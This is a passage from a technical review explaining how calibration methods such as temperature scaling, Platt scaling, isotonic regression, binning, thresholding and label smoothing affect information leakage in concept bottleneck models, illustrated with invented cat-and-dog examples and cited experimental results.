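The formula can be inverted, so a label predictor could convert each q back to z and then apply the old label predictor, which would give the same output for every input. These methods change the calibration error in the Brier score but not the refinement term.

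The proof assumes exact numbers, and its conclusion can fail when probabilities are rounded. Logits of 8 and 12 both give a probability of 1.000 to three decimal places, so a label predictor that receives rounded probabilities cannot distinguish them. Dividing the logits by 4 first gives 0.881 and 0.953. Calibrating the raw logits can therefore give the label predictor more information than the original rounded probabilities did. Rounding also affects the fit. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) warns that a temperature fitted to rounded, nearly certain probabilities only approximates one fitted to raw logits.

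The proof also assumes that a and b are the same for every input. In some extensions of temperature scaling that Mattei and Loureiro describe, a neural network sets the temperature. If that network has access to the input, the recalibrated score can contain information that was not in the logit. In a CBM, this would create a new path for leakage.

### Linear label predictors on logits

In the sequential and joint bird models of Koh and colleagues, the label predictor is a single linear layer that receives concept logits. It gives each species a score

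s = v + Σ w_j · z_j

where z_j is the logit of concept j, w_j is its weight, and v is a constant. Platt scaling replaces z_j with u_j = a_j · z_j + b_j. The same score can be written in terms of the new values as

s = v′ + Σ w′_j · u_j, with w′_j = w_j / a_j and v′ = v − Σ w_j · b_j / a_j

These new weights exactly cancel the recalibration, so every species' score and every prediction stay the same. With a single temperature T, the new weights are T times the old ones, and v does not change.

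Retraining may not produce exactly these weights, because training often penalizes large weights or stops early. A temperature of 2 requires doubling the weights, which quadruples a penalty on squared weights. A retrained label predictor might then use the leaked information less, but the concept outputs still contain it, and a weaker penalty would let the label predictor use it again.

### Linear label predictors on probabilities

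Other CBMs pass probabilities to the label predictor, including the joint models in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) and the standard CBMs that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues use for comparison, which also have a linear label predictor. New weights in a linear label predictor cannot generally cancel the recalibration of these probabilities, because σ(z/T) is not a linear function of σ(z) unless T is 1. Recalibration therefore changes which functions the predictor can compute, even though it preserves the information in the probabilities.

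In this invented example, the label predictor must tell a cat from two dogs.

| Picture | "Fur" and "tail" before | Sum | "Fur" and "tail" with T = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dog | 0.5 and 0.9 | 1.40 | 0.500 and 0.750 | 1.250 |
| Cat | 0.7 and 0.7 | 1.40 | 0.604 and 0.604 | 1.209 |
| Second dog | 0.9 and 0.5 | 1.40 | 0.750 and 0.500 | 1.250 |

Before scaling, the cat's probabilities are exactly halfway between those of the two dogs. Any linear score for the cat is therefore the average of the dogs' scores, so no cut-off can separate the cat from both dogs. After scaling, a label predictor can add the two probabilities and predict "cat" when the sum is below 1.23. Scaling can also make the cat impossible for a linear label predictor to identify, as it would if the concept predictor had started with the probabilities on the right and a temperature of 0.5 had turned them into those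 on the left.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, analyse this problem for systems in which one model's output is another's input. They divide the second model's excess error into three parts. In a CBM, these would be the error that the best possible label predictor would make with the given scores, the error from restricting the label predictor to a simple form, and the error from limited training data. Temperature and Platt scaling leave the first part unchanged but can raise or lower the other two. In one of their examples, a linear second model gets worse, even after retraining, when the first model's predictions become more accurate.

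If label accuracy drops after a designer calibrates the concepts and retrains a linear label predictor, the drop does not show that calibration removed leaked information, because a more flexible label predictor might recover all of it.

### How softening can widen differences

Many networks are overconfident, and the usual remedy is a temperature above 1. For very confident predictions, this softening enlarges the small differences between probabilities that leakage relies on. The table shows the effect of T = 2 on four pairs of probabilities.

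| Probabilities before | Difference | Probabilities after | Difference | Logit difference, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 and 0.99 | 0.009 | 0.969 and 0.909 | 0.061 | 2.31 and 1.16 |
| 0.96 and 0.94 | 0.020 | 0.830 and 0.798 | 0.032 | 0.43 and 0.21 |
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.100 | 0.750 and 0.667 | 0.083 | 0.81 and 0.41 |
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.551 and 0.500 | 0.051 | 0.41 and 0.20 |

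The first difference becomes almost seven times as large, while the last is roughly halved. The first grows because the sigmoid is nearly flat at high logits, so logits of 6.9 and 4.6 both give probabilities close to 1 despite being far apart. Halving them moves them to a steeper part of the curve, where their probabilities differ more.

The general rule comes from the slope of the new probability q as a function of the old probability p:

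dq/dp = (1/T) · q(1 − q) / (p(1 − p))

At p = 0.5, the slope is 1/T, so a temperature above 1 shrinks small differences there. Near 0 and 1, the slope can be very large because p(1 − p) is tiny. With T = 2, small differences grow when p is above about 0.89 or below about 0.11, and shrink in between.

The wider differences are easier to use because the label predictor needs smaller weights. For a difference of 0.009 to change a label's score by 1, it needs a weight of about 111, but after softening, a weight of about 16 is enough. A penalty on large weights might have kept the label predictor from using the original difference, but would do little to stop it from using the new one. This applies to CBMs that pass on probabilities. In a CBM that passes on logits, the same calibration step can make leaked information harder to use, since a temperature of 2 halves every difference between logits.

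The wider differences can affect a label predictor even if it isn't retrained. Suppose its score for "cat" is 100 times the difference between the "fur" and "tail" probabilities. For a cat with probabilities of 0.96 for "fur" and 0.94 for "tail", the score is 2.0, which gives an 88% probability of "cat". After softening with T = 2, the score is 3.2 and the probability is 96%. Softening has made the concept predictor less confident, but it has made the label predictor more confident in response to the same leaked signal.

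Interventions can also do more harm after softening. The dog in the earlier example has probabilities of 0.94 for "fur" and 0.96 for "tail", and confirming the fur changes this score from −2 to +4. Softening lowers the probability of "tail" to 0.830, so the same correction then gives +17. Retraining could reduce the weight from 100 to about 62, which would bring the score for an uncorrected cat back to 2.0. The correction would still give the dog about +10.5, because softening has moved the predicted value of "tail" further from 1.

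### Frozen and retrained label predictors

Calibrating each concept with a separate map can distort how a frozen label predictor compares concepts. Suppose the label predictor now receives logits and gives "cat" a score of 10 · (fur − tail), answering "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" otherwise. The data also include animals without fur or a tail that get similar logits, so the calibrated probabilities for cats and dogs are below 1. Platt scaling gives a = 0.5 for "fur" and a = 0.8 for "tail", with b = 0 for both.

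| | "Fur" logit | "Tail" logit | Frozen score | Retrained score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, before calibration | 3.18 | 2.75 | +4.3 | |
| Dog, before calibration | 2.75 | 3.18 | −4.3 | |
| Cat, after calibration | 1.59 | 2.20 | −6.1 | +4.3 |
| Dog, after calibration | 1.38 | 2.54 | −11.7 | −4.3 |

The frozen label predictor now predicts "dog" for both animals. If cats and dogs are equally common, its accuracy in telling them apart falls from 100% to 50%, the same as guessing. But a retrained label predictor can recover the original scores by using the weights 10/0.5 = 20 for "fur" and −10/0.8 = −12.5 for "tail". This is hidden leakage, which the frozen label predictor no longer shows but a retrained one can still use. A test for leakage therefore has to include retraining, because someone who tested only the frozen label predictor could conclude that calibration had removed the leakage.

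A single temperature for all concepts is less disruptive. In this example it would keep the sign of the score, so the frozen label predictor would still classify every cat and dog correctly, but with less confidence. If its scores also include constants, sharing a temperature has the same effect on its decisions as multiplying those constants by T, which may change some predictions, typically towards labels with larger constants.

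Feng, Qian and Tang (2025), in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, describe a forecaster who gives a 99% chance of rain before every rainy day and 1% before every dry day. These forecasts are slightly miscalibrated, but anyone who has compared past forecasts with the weather can tell from them exactly when it will rain. A retrained label predictor similarly learns from data what each score indicates, while a frozen one still uses the scores as it did before calibration.

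### Calibrating before or after training the label predictor

In sequential training, a designer can calibrate the concept scores first and then train the label predictor on them. The label predictor then learns from the same kind of scores it will receive later, but all the leaked information is available to it from the start. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* credits sequential training with avoiding a mismatch between training and use. Calibrating after the label predictor has been trained, without retraining it, brings such a mismatch back because the predictor receives inputs on a scale it has not seen. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, who freeze the rest of the model while fitting their Platt maps, note that label accuracy can change slightly.

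Even early calibration can leave a mismatch if the label predictor is trained on the same images as the concept predictor. An overfitted concept predictor might give a fur probability of 0.999 to every training image with fur and to no others. Among new images given 0.999, only 97% might have fur, so a map fitted to held-out images would lower this value to about 0.97. That is correct for new images but too low for the training images, all of which have fur. Training the label predictor on images that the concept predictor has not seen avoids this problem.

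Joint training makes early calibration difficult because the concept scores keep changing while the label predictor learns. A designer can calibrate after training and either keep the label predictor frozen or retrain it with the concept predictor fixed. But if the concept predictor learned to encode label information in its scores, the retrained label predictor can still use that information after the scores are rescaled.

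Independent training is the simplest case because the label predictor hasn't learned any comparison between soft scores that calibration could break. If the predictor is linear, calibration also makes its average label score the same as it would be with the true concepts, because each calibrated probability averages to the share of inputs that have the concept. This removes a systematic error that miscalibrated concepts would cause, but it doesn't guarantee better accuracy on individual inputs.

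In a CBM that passes logits to the label predictor, calibration also affects interventions. The log-odds of 0 and 1 are infinite, so the designer has to choose finite values to stand for "absent" and "present". If "present" was 5 before applying a temperature of 2, it should be 2.5 afterwards. If the designer retrains the label predictor and its weights double to offset the halved logits, leaving the value at 5 gives each correction twice its intended effect.

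## Isotonic regression, binning, thresholding and label smoothing

Temperature and Platt scaling map different scores to different values, so a retrained label predictor can recover whatever information the scores contained. Isotonic regression, histogram binning and thresholding can give the same value to inputs that had different scores, and no later step can use that score to tell them apart. How much leaked information this removes depends on where the boundaries between merged groups fall, and none of these methods uses the task label to place them. Label smoothing changes how the concept predictor learns, and may prevent some of the extra information from entering the scores.

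### The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm

Isotonic regression fits the non-decreasing map from scores to probabilities that has the smallest squared error on held-out inputs. The map can otherwise have any shape. *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) describes the usual fitting method, the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which dates from 1955.

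1. Sort the held-out inputs by score, and give each one its true concept value, 0 or 1.
2. Look for two neighbouring groups where the group with lower scores has a value at least as high as the group with higher scores. At the start, each input is its own group.
3. Merge the two groups, and give the merged group the share of its inputs that have the concept.
4. Repeat until the values rise from every group to the next.

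Here is the algorithm on eight invented photographs and the concept "fur".

| Raw score | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur present | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Merge 0.25 and 0.40 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Merge 0.60 and 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Add 0.55 to that group | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 1 | 1 |

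The last two photographs both have the value 1, so they merge and keep that value. The eight scores have become four levels: 0 (one photograph), 0.5 (two), 0.667 (three) and 1 (two). Each level equals the fraction of its photographs that show fur, so the new probabilities are perfectly calibrated on these eight photographs, though not necessarily on others.

Most new photographs will have scores between those in the table, and implementations differ in how they handle these. Some use a step function, which gives every new score one of the four levels. Others draw a straight line from one level to the next, so scores between 0.40 and 0.55 all get different values, and only scores within a level's range, such as 0.55 to 0.75, are merged. A designer who wants to remove information should check which version the software uses. The examples below assume a step function with each step halfway between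 neighbouring scores.

### Histogram binning

Histogram binning sets the groups beforehand, for example as ten score ranges of equal width, and replaces every score in a bin with the share of the bin's held-out inputs that have the concept. In the example, four bins of two photographs each give 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. There are only two distinct values because three of the bins happen to have the same share of photographs with fur.

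Binning doesn't require the calibrated values to rise with the original predictions, so it can keep information that isotonic regression discards. Feng and colleagues describe a weather forecaster who announces a 0%, 49%, 51% or 100% chance of rain. It never rains after a 0% forecast and always rains after a 100% forecast, but it rains on 51% of the days with a 49% forecast and on 49% of the days with a 51% forecast. Isotonic regression would merge the two middle forecasts into 50%. Binning with a separate bin for each forecast would swap them, which corrects the error and keeps all the information. The loss from merging is negligible here, since the two forecasts cover only 1% of days and hardly differ.

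### The data-processing inequality

Let z be a concept's raw score and q = m(z) its value after merging. The information about the label y then splits into two parts:

I(y; z) = I(y; q) + I(y; z | q)

The last term is what the raw scores reveal about the label among inputs that share the same level. It cannot be negative, so

I(y; q) ≤ I(y; z)

This is the data-processing inequality. Merging scores can lower the information about the label but never raise it. The two sides are equal only if, once the level is known, the exact score gives no further information about the label. The inequality also holds conditional on the true concepts, so merging either lowers leakage, as Ragkousis and Parbhoo define it, or leaves it unchanged. The same is true for several concepts, each with its own map.

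As with temperature scaling, a frozen or linear label predictor can still become more accurate, because the inequality concerns only the information in the scores. Merging can also lose information about the concept, because the inequality applies to the concept as well as the label. Photographs with scores of 0.55 and 0.75 may differ in how likely they are to show fur, but their merged scores no longer show this difference.

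### Which differences survive

Suppose the concept predictor encodes the label in its "fur" score by giving cats and dogs slightly different values. The four-level map from the example affects two such codes as follows.

| Cat's score | Dog's score | Difference | Cat after merging | Dog after merging | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0 |
| 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.667 | 0.5 | 0.167 |

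A difference of 0.20 disappears because both scores lie within one level. A difference of 0.01 becomes almost seventeen times as large because a step lies between the scores. The size of a code is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will be preserved.

Isotonic regression places its steps according to how often the concept is present. With unlimited held-out data, it would merge two neighbouring scores only if fur were no more common at the higher one. Suppose the concept predictor encodes the class by raising the fur score slightly for cats and lowering it slightly for dogs. If every animal has fur, all scores merge into one level and the code disappears. If some animals have no fur, the share with fur can still rise with the score throughout, so no scores merge and the code stays.

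The amount of merging depends heavily on the amount of held-out data. When the share of inputs with the concept rises smoothly with the score, the number of levels grows roughly as the cube root of the number of held-out inputs, so eight times as much data gives about twice as many levels. More data makes the probabilities more accurate but also lets them carry more leaked information.

Several concepts together can encode much more information than one. Ten concepts with four levels each allow 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, compared with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 for ten hard concepts. A real model will use only some of these combinations, but a code that distinguishes cats from dogs needs just two. If all ten scores carry the code, and each concept's map independently has a 30% chance of placing a step between the cat and dog scores, there is a 97% chance that at least one map does so.

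### Small calibration sets

When there are few held-out inputs, much of the merging is due to chance. Suppose two neighbouring scores have true fur rates of 60% and 70%. With ten held-out photographs at each score, there is about a 40% chance that fur will appear no more often at the higher score than at the lower one, in which case isotonic regression merges them. With 200 photographs at each, the chance is about 2%. A different held-out sample would produce different levels, so a code that disappears under one split of the data may survive under another.

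Some levels also arise by chance. In the example, the lowest level is 0 because of a single photograph without fur, and any later photograph with a low enough score gets a probability of exactly 0. That probability is overconfident, and it is unusable in a CBM that passes on logits, because the logit of 0 is minus infinity. Designers have to limit the range of the probabilities, as Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana did to keep their error measure finite.

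They also compared isotonic regression with Platt scaling on calibration sets of 32 to 8,192 cases, using boosted decision trees (classifiers that add up the votes of many trees) on eight tasks. Below about 2,000 cases, Platt scaling gave a lower average squared error than isotonic regression, which is less constrained and overfits more easily. A fifth of the 5,994 training photographs in the CUB bird data would give a calibration set of about 1,200, and a concept found in 10% of these would have only about 120 positive examples. Concept scores from a neural network may behave differently from tree scores, but isotonic regression looks like a poor choice for most CUB concepts.

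Using the training data for calibration is worse still. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana point out that if a classifier separates the training examples perfectly, isotonic regression returns only zeros and ones. Calibrating an overfitted concept predictor this way would unintentionally produce a hard CBM.

### Thresholding and leakage through errors

Thresholding merges probabilities at a single boundary into two levels, the fewest that can carry information, but it doesn't calibrate them. If the thresholded concept is right for 90% of images, its expected calibration error is exactly 0.10, because every prediction has 100% confidence. Replacing the 0 and the 1 with the share of held-out images in each group that have the concept would calibrate the predictions and leave their information unchanged, as long as the two shares differ.

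A hard concept's errors can still depend on the label, even though it has no decimals that could encode extra information. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common and all have fur, and the concept predictor misses the fur of 20% of dogs, perhaps the short-haired ones, but of no cats. A prediction of "no fur" then always means a dog. A label predictor that learns this can classify 60% of the animals correctly instead of 50%, and the hard concept leaks about 0.11 bits. If ten concepts had such errors, independently of each other, a label predictor could reach 95% accuracy.

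The label predictor can learn this if it is trained on thresholded predictions, especially if the concept predictor makes similar mistakes on the training images and on new ones. It cannot learn this if it is trained only on true concepts, because they don't contain the concept predictor's errors.

Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) say in *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* that hard CBMs also leak, but they are referring to a different case, the meaningless concepts that Mahinpei and colleagues defined by random cuts. In the task of telling whether a digit (0, 1, 6 or 7) was even, label accuracy with hard concepts rose from 55.8% with one concept to 73.3% with ten and 78.3% with a hundred. With soft concepts, it rose from 59.2% to 82.7% and 92.4%.

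The hard concepts in this comparison appear to be the true values, meaning the side of each cut on which an image lies. They predict the label because a random cut separates some digits from others. Their accuracy is a good reason to distrust high accuracy as evidence that concepts are meaningful, but it isn't leakage in the sense of information beyond the true value. Neither paper measures leakage through errors that depend on the label.

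Sun and colleagues' remedy may encourage such errors. They drop the trained label predictor and add up the probabilities of the concepts on each class's list, so the model can't compare "fur" with "tail" to tell apart two classes that have both. But they also label each training image only with concepts on its class's list. A visible concept that isn't on the list counts as absent, so the concept predictor has to recognize the class to predict the labels correctly.

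### Hard CBMs that average over sampled concepts

The hard CBM of Havasi and colleagues does not use a threshold. Its label predictor trains on true concepts, and at test time the model averages the label predictions for 200 random draws of the concept values. This approximates

P(y | x) = Σ P(c | x) · P(y | c), summed over all combinations c of concept values

Suppose there is one concept, and the label has a probability of 0.9 when the concept is present and 0.1 when it is absent. If the concept has probability p, the average label probability is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), or 0.1 + 0.8p.

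| Concept probability | Label probability, averaged over samples | Label probability with a threshold at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.892 | 0.9 |
| 0.80 | 0.740 | 0.9 |
| 0.51 | 0.508 | 0.9 |
| 0.49 | 0.492 | 0.1 |

Calibration matters even though the label predictor receives only zeros and ones, because the final prediction still depends on the exact concept probability. If the concept predictor outputs 0.99 when the correct value is 0.8, the label probability is 0.892 instead of 0.74. A doctor who treats patients with a label probability above 0.85 would treat this one because of the calibration error. Thresholding the concept probability would remove the effect of this error, but only because the model would output a label probability of 0.9 in both cases.

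Calibrating each concept separately is not enough if concepts depend on each other. Suppose a blurred picture shows an animal with either fur or scales, and the model gives each a probability of 0.5. Both probabilities can be perfectly calibrated, but sampling them independently will produce an animal with both or neither half of the time, and these combinations are absent from the label predictor's training data. Havasi and colleagues' autoregressive version avoids this by conditioning each concept on the ones already sampled.

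Sampling also weakens codes in the probabilities. In the earlier example, the joint model gives cats 0.96 for "fur" and 0.94 for "tail", and dogs the reverse. A label predictor that receives these probabilities can identify every animal. One that receives a single draw for each concept can be right at most 51% of the time, because both draws are usually 1. This protection depends on the label predictor receiving one draw at a time. If it received the average of 200 draws for each concept, it would be right about 82% of the time by comparing the averages. Havasi and colleagues average the label predictions instead, so their label predictor never receives averaged concepts.

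They compared the label accuracy of hard and soft CBMs on the bird photographs and on hospital records. The hospital task is to predict a patient's early warning score, from 0 to 15, using 22 concepts such as "severe fever".

| Model | Hospital records | CUB |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 45.9% | 72.8% |
| Soft, sequential | 47.6% | 73.9% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 48.0% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 48.0% | 82.7% |
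| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 47.9% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 46.6% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 48.5% | 81.7% |

The cleanest comparison is between the hard model and the soft independent model on the hospital records. Both train their two parts separately on true values, with the same kinds of network, and both predict all concepts correctly for 38.7% of cases. At test time, the hard model averages over samples, while the soft model feeds probabilities to a label predictor trained only on zeros and ones. The hard model scores 0.7 points higher.

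The sequential soft model is another point better than the hard one. Leakage may explain this gap, but the soft model's label predictor could also have learned to correct for miscalibrated or dependent concepts. Havasi and colleagues attribute the gap to the hard model's simple concept predictor. The autoregressive result supports this explanation, since the autoregressive model beats every soft model on this task without training its label predictor on soft scores.

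The bird results are harder to interpret. The hard models' label predictor has a hidden layer of 200 units, while the soft models' is linear, and the hard models trained for at least 150 passes through the data instead of 60. The hard model's lead over the soft sequential one, 79.5% against 73.9%, therefore cannot be attributed to hard concepts alone.

### Monte Carlo dropout

In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues also try to keep some uncertainty without the leakage, using Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off random neurons while a network trains, to reduce overfitting. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on at test time, runs the network many times on the same input and averages the outputs. They compare averaging the soft concept predictions with thresholding each run's prediction before averaging, which gives the share of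 runs in which the network found the concept.

The label predictor was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the majority label among the three training inputs with the most similar concept values. It can use almost any pattern in the scores and needs no training, so low accuracy is good evidence that little usable information is left. The "blobs" data sets are clusters of points in two dimensions with two equally common labels.

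| Data | Soft | Thresholded | Dropout, soft average | Dropout, thresholded average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blobs: the concept is easy to predict and unrelated to the label | 0.856 | 0.495 | 0.837 | 0.497 |
| No-concept blobs: every concept is absent | 0.981 | 0.474 | 0.979 | 0.487 |
| Ambiguous blobs: the concept is slightly uncertain for one label | 0.995 | 0.486 | 0.998 | 0.595 |
| Overlapping blobs: the concept is impossible to determine for one label | 0.997 | 0.519 | 0.993 | 0.952 |
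| Odd or even digits, without threes and fours | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.649 | 0.502 |
| Odd or even digits, all digits | 0.642 | 0.596 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

The concepts in the digit tasks are "is a three" and "is a four". On the blobs and no-concept blobs, and on the digits without threes and fours, the true concepts carry no information about the label, so accuracy above 0.5 must come from leakage. Averaging soft predictions hardly reduced the leakage. Plain thresholding removed it, and so did averaging thresholded predictions. The averaging probably worked because all runs give the same thresholded prediction for an input far from the boundary, so its average is exactly 0 or 1 regardless of its distance.

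The task with all ten digits tests for leakage through errors. The true concepts determine the label for threes and fours, which are about a fifth of the images. For the rest, a guess is right half the time, so the true concepts allow an accuracy of about 0.60. Thresholded predictions reached 0.596, which shows no sign of leakage. But handwritten digits are easy to recognize, so there can't have been many errors.

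On the overlapping blobs, the thresholded average reached 0.952, with repetitions ranging from 0.698 to 1. Lockhart and colleagues count this as a success because the method preserved useful uncertainty. Inputs with an uncertain concept have one label, and inputs with a clear concept have the other. But here too, the true concept carries no information about the label, so this is leakage by Ragkousis and Parbhoo's definition, even though the scores reflect real uncertainty about the concept.

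These experiments date from 2022 and use small networks and toy data. They show that thresholding can remove leakage, and that averaging over many runs removes it only if each run discards the detail first.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing replaces the training targets 0 and 1 with less extreme values. For K classes and a smoothing strength α, the new target is (1 − α) times the old one plus α/K. A yes-or-no concept has K = 2, so α = 0.1 turns 1 into 0.95 and 0 into 0.05.

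*When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) found that label smoothing improves the calibration of overconfident networks about as well as temperature scaling. On the CIFAR-100 image dataset, label smoothing cut the expected calibration error from 0.150 to 0.024, and temperature scaling, with a temperature of 1.9, cut it to 0.021. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, label smoothing cut the error from 0.071 to 0.035, and temperature scaling cut it to 0.022.

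Label smoothing loses detail because of how networks fit their training images. With targets of 0 and 1, a network can always improve its fit by raising the logit of an image that has the concept, and some images end up with much higher logits than others. With a target of 0.95, the best logit is 2.94 for every image that has the concept, and a flexible network can reach it. The smoothed targets do not discard information by themselves. If a fraction π of the inputs in some group have the concept, the best prediction for the group under smoothing is (1 − α)π + α/2, which determines π.

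Müller and colleagues took 300 airplanes and 300 dogs from the CIFAR-10 training images and estimated how much the difference between the "airplane" and "dog" logits revealed about which of the 600 images the network had received. The maximum would be 9.2 bits. The estimate rose early in training and then fell, especially with label smoothing, to slightly above one bit, which is just enough to tell an airplane from a dog.

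They also saw the consequences in distillation, where a small "student" network learns from the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". On handwritten digits, a teacher trained with label smoothing had a lower test error than one trained with dropout (0.59% against 0.67%), but its student had a higher test error (0.91% against 0.74%). Distillation works because the probabilities contain information beyond the predicted class, and leakage comes from the same extra information. A method that makes distillation work less well might therefore reduce leakage too.

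*Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) disputes part of this account, arguing that smoothing also moves the clusters of similar classes further apart, which makes them easier to distinguish. This objection probably matters less for a CBM. In a predictor for the concept "fur", the clusters are "fur" and "no fur", and a larger gap between them expresses the concept itself. Leaked information about whether the animal is a cat or a dog lies in the differences within a cluster.

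A more serious concern is that Müller and colleagues measured the loss of information on training images. On validation images, they saw a tight cluster spread out again over the full range of confidence. In a sequential CBM, a label predictor trained on the same images as the concept predictor would then have little leaked detail to learn from, but the concept predictions for new images could still contain it. Retraining the label predictor on held-out images might bring the leakage back, so the leakage would only be hidden.

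The data-processing inequality does not rule out more leakage under label smoothing, because smoothing produces a different network whose scores are not a function of the old ones. In joint training, smoothing could even reduce the concept loss added by encoding extra information in the probabilities. Suppose every animal has fur and a tail and the concept predictor has learned this fully. With ordinary targets, both probabilities are close to 1, and lowering one of them to 0.98 raises the concept loss by 0.020. With α = 0.1, both probabilities are 0.95, and moving them to 0.96 and 0.94 creates the same difference but raises the loss by only 0.002. For a CBM that passes on logits, smoothing has the opposite effect. Logits of 10 and 8 add less than 0.0004 to the loss with ordinary targets, while the same difference centred on 2.94 adds about 0.05 with smoothing.

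In *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and Its Impact on Refinement*, Singh, Bay and colleagues (2021) tested label smoothing and three related methods: entropy regularization, which penalizes confident predictions; mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels; and focal loss, which gives less weight to images that the network already classifies well. They used AUC to measure how well a network's confidence separates its correct predictions from its wrong ones. On CIFAR-10, label smoothing lowered one network's calibration error from 4.8% to 3.9% but also lowered this AUC from 90.9% to 76.0%. In a two-class problem, a temperature shared by all inputs could not have lowered the AUC, because it keeps the order of the predictions.

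The effect was much smaller on the bird photographs, where the networks predicted the species without concepts. Label smoothing reduced the calibration error from 6.7% to 4.4% and the AUC from 87.0% to 86.1%, and the other methods lowered the AUC by 0.7 to 1.8 points. On ImageNet, smoothing raised the calibration error from 3.4% to 5.9%, in contrast to Müller and colleagues' result with a different network. Singh and colleagues suspect that the damage depends on overfitting, since their ImageNet network classified only about 78% of its training images correctly. If a network is barely overconfident, softer targets can improve its calibration only slightly and may make it underconfident.

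None of this measures leakage, and there seems to be no published test of how label smoothing, isotonic regression or histogram binning affects leakage in a CBM. The nearest evidence on training-time methods comes from *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), which adds a penalty on the information that concept representations keep about the input. The penalty lowered two leakage scores on a bird data set and two other image data sets, for every type of CBM compared. But it targets the excess information directly, whereas label smoothing would remove it only as a side effect of preventing overconfidence.

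## Why a perfectly calibrated concept predictor can still leak

In the earlier example, where every animal has fur and a tail, calibration removed the leaked information. It cannot do so when the correct probabilities differ between cats and dogs. Calibration depends on how well a score matches how often the concept occurs, whereas leakage depends on how much information the score adds about the label beyond the true concept, so a predictor can do well on either one and badly on the other.

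Three invented examples show this. Each has 1,000 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs, and one concept, "collar".

### Calibrated scores that reveal the label

Suppose half of the cats wear a collar, but thick fur hides every cat's neck. Half of the dog photographs show a dark band across the neck, and the band is a collar in 80% of them. The other dogs show no band, but 20% of them wear a collar. The concept predictor gives each photograph the correct probability of a collar, which is 0.5 for a cat, 0.8 for a dog with a band and 0.2 for a dog without one.

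| Animals | Score for "collar" | Photographs | With a collar | Share with a collar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 0.5 | 500 | 250 | 0.5 |
| Dogs without a band | 0.2 | 250 | 50 | 0.2 |
| Dogs with a band | 0.8 | 250 | 200 | 0.8 |

Half of the cats and half of the dogs wear a collar, so the true concept carries no information about the label. But the predictor gives a score of 0.5 to every cat and to no dog, so the score determines the label. Leakage, as Ragkousis and Parbhoo define it, is therefore one bit, the maximum for two equally common labels.

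No calibration method would correct these scores, because they are already calibrated. With enough held-out data, temperature scaling would choose T = 1, and Platt scaling would choose a = 1 and b = 0. Isotonic regression would keep all three levels, since the share with a collar rises with the score. Histogram binning would return the same values unless a bin was wide enough to hold two of them.

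More training on the concepts would not help either. The correct probabilities minimize the expected concept loss, so a concept predictor trained only on collars, with unlimited data, would learn exactly these scores.

A linear label predictor could use only part of this leak. The cats' score lies between the two dog scores, so a single cut-off could classify at most 75% of the animals correctly. A small neural network could learn that a score of 0.5 means "cat" and reach 100%.

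Intervening with the true concept on every photograph would then reduce label accuracy from 100% to 50%. In models that pass logits to the label predictor, designers usually represent "present" and "absent" by the 95th and 5th percentiles of the concept's scores, as Almudévar and colleagues explain. Here, those percentiles are the logits of 0.8 and 0.2, which occur only for dogs, so the label predictor outputs "dog" whatever the user enters for "collar".

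On the same photographs, a predictor could instead give every animal a probability of 0.5, the overall share with a collar. It would also be calibrated, but it would not leak. Perfect calibration therefore doesn't determine the amount of leakage, even on a single data set.

### Scores that do not leak

In the second example, the concept predictor recognizes every collar but is badly underconfident.

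| True concept | Score for "collar" | Photographs | Share with a collar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 0.65 | 500 | 1 |
| Absent | 0.35 | 500 | 0 |

The expected calibration error is 0.35. But the score always takes one value when the concept is present and another when it is absent, so it carries no information about the label beyond the true concept, however the collars are divided between cats and dogs. Calibration would move the two values to 1 and 0 and leave leakage at zero.

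In the third example, the concept predictor misclassifies 10% of the photographs. Its error rate is the same for cats and dogs, and the same for animals with and without a collar. Half of the animals wear a collar.

| Reading | Score for "collar" | Photographs | With a collar | Share with a collar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 0.9 | 500 | 450 | 0.9 |
| Absent | 0.1 | 500 | 50 | 0.1 |

These scores are calibrated and do not leak, because among animals with the same true concept, a misreading is as likely for a cat as for a dog. So a soft concept can contain errors and uncertainty without revealing anything extra about the label.

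### Calibration within each label

A score that is calibrated over all animals may be miscalibrated for cats and dogs separately. Suppose that 80% of cats and 20% of dogs in the third example wear a collar.

| | Photographs with score 0.9 | Share with a collar | Photographs with score 0.1 | Share with a collar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 370 | 0.97 | 130 | 0.31 |
| Dogs | 130 | 0.69 | 370 | 0.03 |
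| All | 500 | 0.90 | 500 | 0.10 |

Collars are rare among dogs, so mistakes make up a larger share of the positive readings for dogs than for cats. A score of 0.9 is too low for cats and much too high for dogs.

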